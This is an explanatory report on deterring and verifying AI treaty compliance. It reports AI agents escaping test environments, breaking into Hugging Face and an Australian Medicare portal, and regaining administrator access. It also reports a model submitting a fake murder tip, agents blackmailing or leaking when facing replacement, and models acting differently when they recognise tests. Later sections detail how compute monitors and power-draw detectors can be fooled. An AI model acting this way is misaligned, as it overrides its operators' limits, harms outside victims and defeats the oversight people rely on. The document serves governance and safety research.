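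None of these sentences threatened a punishment, and the most effective one did not mention monitoring. The difference between one cheat and six could be chance, and the rule had an advantage because it named the forbidden conduct exactly. Still, the results give no reason to think that Sonnet needed a threat. None of the remaining cheating moved to a channel that Sonnet's instructions falsely described as unrecorded, as it might have if the risk of discovery had been restraining the model, but there were only a handful of cases. These results come from one model in a single-author preprint, so they need replication.

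Monitoring does not necessarily make models more open. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) tested whether models mentioned hints in their prompts when they explained their reasoning. They did so in 20.7 per cent of normal trials and in 21.8 per cent of trials where they were told that their reasoning was being observed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers asked afterwards, the models confirmed that they had seen the hints in 99.4 per cent of the normal trials. Inspectors who read an agent's reasoning should therefore expect it to be incomplete.

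Direct prohibitions have also failed in more serious situations. In 2025 Anthropic published a study of agents that faced either replacement by a newer model or a change in their assigned goal. According to *Treaty-Following AI*, agents based on a range of leading models took harmful actions such as blackmail and leaking sensitive information, often despite direct orders not to. Ghosh's rule may have worked better because Sonnet gave up only a passed test by obeying it. The prospect of replacement resembles a punishment more closely than anything in the other experiments, yet it led to misconduct. However, replacement did not depend on bad behaviour, so the agents could not have averted it by behaving well.

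### Why good behaviour in a test may not last

A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will look safer than it is. Suppose an agent breaks a rule half the time when it believes the situation is real and never when it suspects a test. If it recognises 90 per cent of tests, researchers will see violations in 5 per cent of tests. If it mistakes 10 per cent of real situations for tests, it will break the rule in 45 per cent of real situations. Tests could also make a model look less safe than it is, if it treats them as fiction and behaves worse than it would in reality.

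Researchers can make tests more realistic, but it is hard to know whether they have succeeded. Okamoto and colleagues set their experiment in an ordinary workplace chat to make it more realistic. In Ghosh's study, the models almost never remarked that a task looked like a test. But the record left out their private reasoning, so they may have suspected a test without saying so.

The more monitoring improves an AI system's behavior, the less a monitored test shows about how the system behaves unmonitored. If Sonnet cheats less when told about recording, a model that assumes every test is recorded may behave better in tests than in secret use. An international inspector's visit would have the same problem.

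### Responding to words and bearing a cost

Punishment deters a system only if the system expects a consequence that it would rather avoid. The purchasing experiment does not show deterrence of this kind, because a fictional company would have paid the fine. Ghosh's notices also did not mention any consequence for Sonnet. These models may have responded because audits are associated with careful behaviour in their training data, or because developers penalised cheating during training.

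To find out whether a model weighs expected penalties, researchers would need to carry out penalties repeatedly and let the agent learn from them. They could then vary the size and likelihood of the penalty without changing the wording. An agent that weighed expected penalties would respond to both, and might resume its misconduct once the penalties stopped. The marketplace study came closest to this, since the seller actually lost reputation within the simulation, but the model did not adjust its lying to fit the penalty rule.

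Whoever deploys an agent controls its instructions. A government that wants to keep a treaty can easily add a clear rule or a monitoring notice, which may prevent some unintended breaches. But if a government plans to breach the treaty deliberately, it can leave these out or tell the agent that the project is urgent and authorised. Other countries' threats influence the agent only if it learns of them and its training makes it respond to them.

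Experiments cited in *Treaty-Following AI* found that delegating tasks to AI agents can also make people more dishonest, because they often find ways to get an agent to cheat without telling it exactly what to do. AI agents complied with requests to cheat much more often than human agents did. An official could take advantage of this by setting an ambitious goal and not asking how the agent achieved it. Penalties could still deter the official, but a vague instruction would make it hard to establish whether the official intended a breach.

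### How treaty-following AI would work

Treaty-following AI would use a rule instead of a threat. A government's AI agents would refuse to violate a named treaty. *Treaty-Following AI* describes one possible design, in which the agent reasons about the treaty in writing before it accepts a goal or takes an action.

Suppose the treaty forbids AI intrusions into foreign networks, and a government asks an agent to look for weaknesses in a domestic power company's computers. The agent discovers that one of the company's backup servers is abroad. It finds the relevant clause and considers whether "foreign" refers to the server's location or its owner. If the text is unclear, the agent consults other legal rules or a tribunal's decisions and ranks the possible interpretations. It then estimates how likely it is that testing the server would breach the treaty. If the legal risk is higher than the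 treaty allows, the agent refuses and might offer to test only the domestic computers.

A full legal analysis before every action would be slow and expensive. The agent could rely on rules of thumb in routine cases, look up how other agents had handled similar questions, or consult a specialised legal agent. It would reserve the full analysis for doubtful cases.

A treaty-following agent would judge an action mainly by whether it is lawful, not by what sanctions its government might face. An agent that obeyed only to spare its government sanctions, like the machines in the legal debate that weigh expected penalties, would break the treaty whenever that seemed worthwhile. *Treaty-Following AI* calls such agents "henchmen".

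The agent could interpret the treaty under the Vienna Convention. Article 31 would require it to read the treaty in good faith, giving the words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. A clear statement of purpose would therefore help close loopholes. The agent would also have to consider later agreements between the parties, how the parties apply the treaty in practice, and other relevant rules of international law. If the meaning remained unclear or led to an absurd result, Article 32 would let the agent consult the negotiating records.

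The parties could make this easier by defining technical terms such as "self-replication" in the treaty. They could also create a tribunal to settle disputes and rule on hypothetical cases. Because agents can search very long documents quickly, the treaty could include far more detailed rules than usual, even for individual data centres, though governments might struggle to agree on them.

### Knowing the law and obeying it

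Kolt uses the term *legal alignment* for the broader aim of making AI systems follow legal rules, principles and methods. This requires a system to understand the law and to act on it, and tests suggest that a system can have one of these abilities without the other.

*Treaty-Following AI* reviews several tests of legal reasoning. In one, researchers anonymously submitted AI-written arguments to the 2025 Jessup competition, in which students argue an imaginary international case. The judges gave the arguments average to superior marks, and a few received nearly perfect ones. They praised the organisation and clarity but found the legal analysis weaker. In a simulated war crimes appeal, GPT-4o followed precedent closely and paid little attention to sympathetic descriptions of the defendant, so it resembled law students more than professional judges.

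A correct answer can also hide a faulty method. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked models about customary international law, the unwritten rules that arise from what states do and accept as law. The models described the right method and gave plausible answers, but further questioning showed that they had relied on general literature searches, including reports by non-profit organisations, instead of evidence of what states had done.

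In 96 per cent of about 6,700 violations in the purchasing experiment, the model mentioned the regulation and then recommended an uncertified supplier anyway. Better legal reasoning alone would not have prevented these violations, because the model already knew about the rule. An agent that follows treaties would need to treat the rule as binding even when a deadline, a manager or a lower price gave it a reason not to.

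### How another state could check the agent

A promise to use treaty-following agents gives other countries little assurance if they cannot tell which agents are running. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests comparing the parameters of a deployed model with those of an approved version, which could reveal later changes. Inspectors could also monitor a data centre's energy use for signs of computation that does not appear in the agent's written reasoning. Another option is to require every agent to connect regularly to a certified server, which would randomly audit its legal judgements or block forbidden actions.

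*Law-Following AI 3*, an earlier proposal for agreements between AI developers, relies on a neutral inspector, bound to keep commercial secrets confidential, who would examine advanced agents and how their developers built them. Both sides would tell their agents to assume the agreement was binding and would have all of them carry it out fully. In a dispute, neither side could use AI to gain a legal advantage unless the other had equal access to the same technology.

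Matching an agent to an approved version proves only that the two are the same. Someone must first test whether the approved version follows the treaty, and the model might recognise that it is being tested.

### Objections and replies

An agent might misinterpret the treaty, especially if an ambiguous clause allows a reading that favours its own government. *Treaty-Following AI* accepts that states will probably want their agents to consider national interests when several readings are defensible, so two countries' agents might apply the same clause differently. It proposes detailed definitions and a human tribunal to address this. *Law-Following AI 3* proposes settling every ambiguity in favour of tighter restrictions on the agents. This would discourage self-serving interpretations, but might also stop agents from doing useful work that the parties meant to allow.

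A government could also try to corrupt the sources its rivals' agents consult. *Treaty-Following AI* cites studies of the Pravda network, a group of websites and social media accounts that published up to 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence AI models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least a third of the time. Similar campaigns could fabricate evidence of how states apply a treaty. The proposed defence is to let agents use only authenticated records. This would protect what an agent looks up, but not what the underlying model learned during training.

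Several agents could also breach a treaty together even if each agent's step seemed lawful by itself. *Treaty-Following AI* leaves this problem largely unsolved. A treaty could make one agent responsible for checking the whole operation, but that agent would need information about what all the others were doing.

A more basic difficulty is that a state could show inspectors a treaty-following agent and secretly use a different one elsewhere. *Treaty-Following AI* argues that many states would struggle to hide data centres from spies, location tracking and analysis of power grid load. It also proposes holding a state responsible for any AI system under its jurisdiction or control, so that using a nominally private agent would not free the state from the treaty. These measures would work best against large operations, because a single agent needs few chips and could carry out a forbidden intrusion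 from an undeclared building.

Finally, an agent might only appear to follow the treaty. *Treaty-Following AI* acknowledges that some models behave differently when they recognise a test, and that models penalised for openly planning misconduct can learn to hide their plans. It suggests that states might not need to understand an agent's reasoning if they can test the agent until they agree that its conclusions are acceptable. Courts similarly rely on the consistency of human judges without reading their minds. But testing is enough only if the agent behaves the same way afterwards. *Treaty-Following AI* considers present agents too unreliable for direct use in such a scheme and calls for research into controls that would hold even when an agent had a strong incentive to break them.

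## What followed when AI systems entered outside networks in 2026

In 2026, AI agents from several developers broke into other organisations' computers. No treaty covered these intrusions, and there is no sign that any company or government ordered them. They are the closest real examples of unintended treaty breaches. The responses of companies and governments give some evidence on whether penalties could prevent more.

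### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems. According to its technical report on the incident, it had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. It relied on an isolated test environment to contain them. The model most involved was a research prototype trained for persistence and for working with other agents. The agents got out of the test environment without being told to, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they had inferred that it might hold solutions to the test.

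OpenAI had several warnings. On 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June responders followed a security alert to an evaluation and found its agents probing the internal network, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of a shared software store. The responders took the store offline and blocked the routes they knew about, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The next day agents reached the public internet by a new route.

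Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, while investigating an alert on its own network, OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials and realised that its agents were probably responsible. It told Hugging Face the same day and the public a day later.

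The agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories, so the company had to investigate the intrusion and replace its credentials. OpenAI rebuilt part of its research infrastructure. By 25 July it had also stopped all training and use of the prototype and of models derived from it, a real loss that it imposed on itself.

OpenAI's staff chose to let the June evaluation continue, though nobody chose the intrusion. The threat of a heavy fine for any escape might have changed that decision, but it might have made no difference on 7 July, when OpenAI had just applied its fixes and apparently thought they were enough.

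### The Australian Medicare portal

An earlier intrusion came to light later. OpenAI had assigned research on medical spending to an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June (still 18 June in the United States), the agent hacked into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data, although OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records.

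OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion, which happened on 18 June in the United States and 19 June in Australia. OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, 29 days before the company sent the email. The email went to an address for tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The Prime Minister's office learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

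The Australian government had not detected the intrusion. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted investigators to find out why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI found the intrusion only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted a search of its past runs, as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports.

Albanese complained directly to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI apologised and created a task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent's access broke no current law and that OpenAI was not expected to face consequences. The Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported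 a crime.

The incident led to plans for new law. On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review. He promised an AI regulator with power to impose significant penalties, and mandatory reporting of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents. The government intends to introduce the legislation in 2027. It will also consider a "failure to prevent" offence. According to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, this would apply to a company that develops a harmful model and does not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The offence would suit unintended breaches because prosecutors would not have to show that anyone wanted the intrusion.

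OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a duty to report. They acknowledged that they could currently choose whether to notify, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. A penalty for intrusions could make voluntary reporting less attractive. If a company pays a fine of 1 for an intrusion it reports, and the victim has a one-in-ten chance of discovering an unreported one, the company has a financial reason to report only if the fine for concealment exceeds 10. Australia expects to give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties, which would make reporting less expensive without raising the fine for concealment.

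### Anthropic's and Google's models

Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models had breached three outside organisations. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) quotes a later Anthropic report on the search that followed. The company began in July by reviewing transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which internet access was supposed to be off. It then reviewed a much wider range of tests, including some that deliberately allowed internet access, and found less serious cases.

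In one of these, on 18 July, a Claude model invented a tip about an unsolved murder and submitted it through a website. A spam filter caught the tip before homicide investigators saw it. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September and notified the Philadelphia police on 7 October. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports that Claude also filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the US State Department's website. Officials did not process them.

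Google's Gemini model gained access to three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test in May, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, which briefly mentions the incident in its coverage of the Medicare case. The article does not say when Google found out, when it told the companies or who bore the cost.

| Incident | Date of the conduct | Developer identified it | Developer told the victim | Days from conduct to notice |
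|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | From 11 July | 20 July | 20 July | 9 |
| Medicare portal (Australian dates) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 83 |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 81 |

Hugging Face waited only nine days for an explanation because it had already detected the attack and made it public. In the other two cases, the victim learned what had happened from the developer almost twelve weeks later. A treaty against AI intrusions would face the same delay in detection if it relied on developers to search their own records and report what they found.

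### Investigations and lawsuits in the United States

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. It took its first steps before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, so the attack cannot have prompted the investigation. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency sent formal demands to OpenAI and Anthropic in October. When the FTC confirmed the investigation, it did not say whether it had found any violation.

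FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has argued that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. His argument applies better to a person who misuses a chatbot than to the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had not told its agents to attack Hugging Face. Still, it suggests that the FTC will look for a responsible company rather than treat the AI system as the offender.

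On 14 October eight US states sued OpenAI in their own courts. Their complaints focus on ChatGPT's effects on users, especially children, but Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children* notes that Iowa and Nebraska also cite the Hugging Face attack. Arkansas wants $10,000 per violation, as Stan (2026) reports in *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*. California sued in November, accusing OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

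These suits rely heavily on consumer protection law, which penalises a company for misleading its customers. OpenAI could reduce that part of its liability by describing its products more cautiously, even if it did not contain its agents any better. Arkansas also asks for a halt to tests of advanced models until adequate safeguards are in place. Such an order would directly prevent intrusions by agents that escape during those tests.

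The White House reacted to Anthropic's October disclosures by demanding that AI companies report incidents immediately and repair any harm. Its Super Intelligence Force, a new federal body that oversees AI, said that this was "not optional", but PJ Media points out that the statement named no penalty for failing to report.

None of these accounts mentions a fine for an intrusion or a claim by one state against another. This does not prove there were none, but it is consistent with the Australian case, in which the government complained to the company. A claim against the United States would have been difficult under the rules on attribution because the agent belonged to a private firm.

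### Did publicity and the threat of penalties work?

Developers changed their conduct after July. OpenAI searched its past runs, announced in August that it would slow the development of its frontier models, and at the end of September delayed the launch of its newest model over safety concerns. Anthropic restricted some types of internet access during testing. If deterrence explains these changes, it worked through publicity and the prospect of lawsuits or regulation, since no court or regulator is reported to have fined either company. Bad publicity may have been especially damaging to OpenAI, which, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*, was preparing to sell shares to the public.

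OpenAI also had its own reason to act. In July its agents gained administrator control over part of the company's cloud infrastructure and access to internal credentials. A company would want to prevent that even if no outsider had heard about it. Engadget adds that it is unclear whether the August slowdown, or the voluntary White House accord that OpenAI signed in September, has made development safer.

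Several of the incidents that came to light after July happened before OpenAI's public disclosure, so they cannot show that publicity failed as a deterrent. The Medicare intrusion took place in June, and Claude sent the false tip three days before the disclosure. The dates of the visa applications are less clear. PJ Media dates 19 of them to August 2025, whereas TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa* gives only August, which a reader would take to mean August 2026.

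OpenAI's timeline gives better grounds for doubt. Its engineers blocked the known routes on 5 and 6 July, and agents found another on 8 July. On 19 July agents running on a different model found signing keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI says the agents attacked Hugging Face because they were trying to solve their assigned tasks. A fine on OpenAI would not have changed those tasks or made the attack less useful for completing them.

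The threat of penalties may therefore have influenced the companies but not their systems. Staff could respond by stopping an evaluation, searching old records or postponing a launch. Those decisions can prevent intrusions, but the delayed launch suggests OpenAI was still not confident in its newest model more than two months after the attack.

### Why the incidents cannot measure deterrence

Nobody can say how these companies would have behaved without the publicity, because no comparable group of developers escaped it. The models also changed during the year, so even an accurate count of intrusions would combine the effects of greater caution and greater ability.

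The number of reported incidents also depends on how hard developers look for them, so a company that stops looking will appear to improve. OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and Anthropic found more cases as it widened its search. If a company's systems make half as many intrusions but the company finds four in five of them instead of one in five, the number it reports will double even though its systems have become safer.

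Developers also control much of the evidence. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, to analyse the Hugging Face attack. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period includes the attack but excludes the warnings in May and June and the decision to let the June evaluation continue. Those earlier events matter most for judging how careful OpenAI was. OpenAI disclosed them in its own report, but outsiders have to rely largely on its account.

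Governments can also be selective about what they disclose. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that Australia published its review's recommendations but not its findings. In September the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that the agent's contacts with other Australian websites appeared "entirely normal". Information Age's later timeline shows that the agent had first tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The government released the underlying documents only after a senator asked for them.

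## Studies and tests of verification

Outsiders learned most of what they know about the 2026 incidents from the companies whose agents caused them. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that rules in the European Union, the United States and China also rely on developers' own reports, and warns that such reports cannot replace outside checks. Verification would give other governments their own evidence.

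Most verification methods work regardless of an AI system's motives. A training run needs chips, electricity, a building and usually staff, whether a minister ordered it or an AI agent started it. Motives do matter when inspectors test how a model behaves, because the model may detect the test and change its behaviour. An agent with hacking skills might also tamper with monitoring software, but it would have more trouble reaching a sensor that isn't connected to its computers.

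*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. States must check that the work an operator declares matches what its chips did, and that this work follows the rules. They must also check that nobody is doing undeclared work, in either a known or a hidden data centre.

### Finding the chips

A state would first declare how many AI chips it has and where they are. Inspectors would then visit the data centres, count the chips, look for signs of tampering and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think states could start such inspections immediately if they agreed to let inspectors in. The visits would reveal chips that had left a declared site, but not undeclared sites.

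Servers in known places could also check a chip's location remotely by timing its replies to their messages. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a message and its reply take 10 milliseconds in total, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. An operator can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer. However, each chip signs its replies with a secret key. If a state extracts the key, a device at the declared site can answer while the real chip works elsewhere. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report, which includes notes from 2026, warns that current chip security would not stop a well-resourced attacker from doing this. The institute, where Scher and Thiergart wrote the report, believes that powerful AI built under present conditions would most likely kill everyone.

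Undeclared chips are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Investigators who know who owns a chip may still not know where it is. Epoch has used public records and satellite images to locate facilities that hold 15 per cent of the chips, although it looked only for large facilities.

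Data centres are recognisable in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery, which look out of place on a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones in the sample.

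Electricity records have a similar limit. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, according to an estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, but 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than a tenth of a megawatt. Millions of ordinary commercial customers use about that much, so the smaller data centres are hard to pick out. These figures also assume that nobody is hiding anything. If a state conceals its chips, Koopmanschap and Barten think that others cannot rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 of them. They add that the 10,000-chip figure rests on a single open study and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

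A company that wants to break a compute limit could also rent chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers calculate each customer's total compute from the number of chips, their peak speed, how heavily the customer used them and for how long. The providers would report to the US government or its auditors twice a year. A customer could stay below the limit at each provider by dividing the work among several, so the providers would need to share information. A three-month training run could also finish before the provider reported it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that reports from intermediaries leave out chips that a developer keeps on its own premises.

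### Measuring electricity

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to know what the chips are doing. Software on a chip can report its activity, but the operator controls that software and could falsify the report. An inspector could instead clamp a sensor around the chip's power cable and measure the current.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested whether physical signals such as power draw reveal what kind of work an H200, a successor to the H100, is doing. They made 930 five-second recordings of the chip as it trained models, ran them or did work unrelated to AI. A detector trained on some of the recordings identified the type of work with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Training is recognisable partly because power dips briefly whenever the chip updates the model's parameters.

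Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training in four ways. The detector recognised three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of the time, even when the disguise being tested was left out of the examples it had learned from. The fourth, which was the hardest to detect, involved training only a small set of added parameters and mixing these brief updates with ordinary use of the model. The detector caught this 48 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model, and at least 98 per cent once the researchers added a rule that looked for the power dip. The disguises also cut training speed by 28 to 69 per cent. At the upper end, a run that normally takes three months would take almost ten, which gives inspectors and informants more time to discover it.

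In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) trained a detector only on the current drawn during permitted work, so that it raises an alarm when the current departs from that pattern. A detector trained on examples of cheating may miss a trick that its designers did not foresee. During a day of recordings from one H200 GPU, Kimpson hid short bursts of training within the permitted use of a model. The detector found all 188 bursts that counted in the test, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

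At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips behaving suspiciously at once, as would happen in a large training run. But Kimpson used a single chip and a model with 168 million parameters, hundreds of times smaller than the earlier 100-billion-parameter example.

The weakest point is the recording of permitted work, which inspectors must make on the operator's own chips. If they forget to record something innocent, such as an idle chip, the detector may raise an alarm almost constantly, which would reveal the mistake. It is more dangerous if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording. Kimpson added about 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold, and the detector then missed every part of one hidden run. It still recognised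 undisguised training, so a routine test would not have exposed the problem.

Measuring how much computation took place is harder than recognising its type. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, explain that the energy an operation uses varies with the numbers involved, their format and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. Suppose declared work fills half of a machine's capacity, and each declared operation could plausibly use from 1 to 1.5 units of energy. An operator who uses only 1 unit per declared operation can put the remaining half-unit towards hidden work without arousing suspicion. If each hidden operation uses half a unit, the operator can run one for every declared operation, which fills the other half of the machine.

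Kimpson and colleagues measured these quantities on the A100, an older Nvidia chip. In the worst case, a power meter alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work may use a faster number format. It is a cautious upper bound, but the researchers also found a schedule that would hide at least 41 per cent. The bound fell to 5.9 per cent if the verifier could re-run the declared work under the same conditions and the operator accepted other restrictions. That is still a lot at a large site, because a secret project using 5.9 per cent of the useful work of 10,000 modern chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven weeks.

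### Checking the records

Inspectors can narrow the gap by asking operators to account for their chips' time. In 30 days, 1,000 chips provide 720,000 chip-hours. If the operator can prove how it used 700,000 of them, the remaining 20,000 could supply about 3 × 10²² FLOP at the speed assumed earlier. The inspectors can then rule out a larger secret training run at that site, but not a smaller one.

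One way to verify a declaration is to repeat the work. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a system that logs every input and output of a model, along with the software version and random numbers used. A separate, trusted server re-runs a random sample and checks that the results match. The system is mainly meant to catch someone smuggling out the model's parameters in its outputs, but the same comparison could expose an operator that declared one model and ran another.

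Re-running work across borders requires a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets. The computations must also be repeatable, because chips can produce slightly different results from identical inputs, and an operator could hide information in those differences.

The operator must also be unable to alter its records later. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting a device on every cable connecting a data centre to the outside world. For each piece of traffic, the device would calculate a *hash*, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, while the operator kept the data. If inspectors later asked to see a piece of traffic, the operator would have to send data that matched its hash to a secure facility for checking. Optical splitters would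 let the operator confirm that the device was sending inspectors only hashes.

Inspectors would need to check only a random sample of records. According to Cankaya and colleagues, if one record in 1,000 is false, a sample of 3,200 has a 96 per cent chance of including a false one, however many records there are. But if one in a million is false, the chance is only about 0.3 per cent. Sampling is therefore better at exposing a large secret project than a single intrusion by an escaped agent. But the victim of an intrusion would know which hour's traffic to ask for. An operator that had deleted the data could not produce a match, which would be evidence against it.

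Cankaya and colleagues have designed the device but not built it. They expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with relatively cheap parts. The device would stop people from secretly sending the results of forbidden work out of the data centre, but not from doing the work there. Inspectors would also have to guard the building against hidden cables and transmitters.

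These checks are much better suited to limits on training than to a ban on AI intrusions. Kimpson's detector would not distinguish an agent that breaks into a foreign network from any other model in use.

### Asking the people involved

Employees may know about a breach that no sensor can detect. Inspectors could interview them separately and compare their answers, and a treaty could protect and reward anyone who reported a violation. Baker and colleagues count both among the methods states could introduce most readily, because neither needs new technology. The success of these methods would depend on how many people were involved, how loyal they were and how well they could lie.

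The chance that someone reports a secret project depends heavily on how many people know about it. If 50 people know and each has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 64 per cent. With five people, it is 10 per cent. This assumes that they decide independently, which is optimistic if a government can threaten all of them and their families. Replacing staff with AI agents would reduce the number of potential informants. If a breach is unintended, staff may have nothing to report until they discover it.

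| Method | What it can catch | What it can miss | Stage in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations and site inspections | Chips missing from declared sites | Undeclared sites | Possible now, if states grant access |
| Satellite images and electricity records | Large undeclared data centres | Small or well-concealed sites | Researchers already use satellite images |
| Current sensors | Training disguised as permitted work | Harmful use of permitted models | Tested on single chips |
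| Network devices that record hashes | Undeclared data leaving a site | Work whose results stay inside | Design by Cankaya and colleagues |
| Re-running declared work | False declarations | Undeclared chips and rare false records | Proposed between states; needs a trusted data centre |
| Interviews and whistleblowing | Any breach that staff know about | Projects with few or loyal staff | Possible now |

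### How soon verification could be ready

Scher and Thiergart think states could probably verify many AI agreements even if they had to do so very soon. They acknowledge that the vast majority of the methods they describe need years of research first. They are optimistic because inspectors who can enter a data centre at any time have less need for sophisticated equipment. Such access would require much more political will than governments have shown so far.

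Baker and colleagues rely more on redundancy, with six layers of verification: security features in chips, network devices, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. If fully developed, each layer could verify compliance largely on its own, so a state would have to defeat all six to cheat undetected. However, they expect that a determined state could get round the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress. The scheme covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

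*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, gives the clearest timetable for verification. It finds that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They would need to install specialised equipment in data centres and build a neutral data centre where both sides could check sensitive work. For rules on AI weapons, the same effort would improve verification only from "very limited" to "limited". Harack and colleagues deliberately assume difficult conditions, including rapid progress in algorithms and training that developers can spread over many small sites with little loss of efficiency.

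These assessments are not independent. Scher is also a co-author of the Oxford report, as is Miles Brundage, who worked on the six-layer scheme. Kulp and Baker also helped carry out some of the electrical tests. The researchers know the subject well, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues), published on 24 November 2026, adds Chinese authors to a largely Western discussion. It distinguishes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Of the methods described above, inspections and interviews are oversight-based, re-running a computation is proof-based, and devices in chips or data centres are infrastructure-based. Shih and colleagues treat the three approaches as complementary. They say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that practical arrangements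 will require more research, testing, and contact with governments and companies.

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected it to be difficult to classify a chip's work by its power consumption if a state was trying to cheat. Experiments by Gargiulo, Kulp and Kimpson in 2026 showed that the method can work on one chip against several known disguises. Amodo, which hosted the H200 used in the tests and has a commercial interest in the field, reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building verification tools and needs governments and companies to say which claims matter most. The next useful test would be on a whole data centre whose operator is free to invent new ways to cheat.

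### Chips that report and chips that refuse

Manufacturers could build some of these checks into the chips. Many chips already have a feature that allows only approved software to start, and Nvidia's Confidential Computing protects code and data while the chip processes them. With better versions, a chip could keep a record of its work that the chip's owner could not alter. Baker and colleagues think this method could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any.

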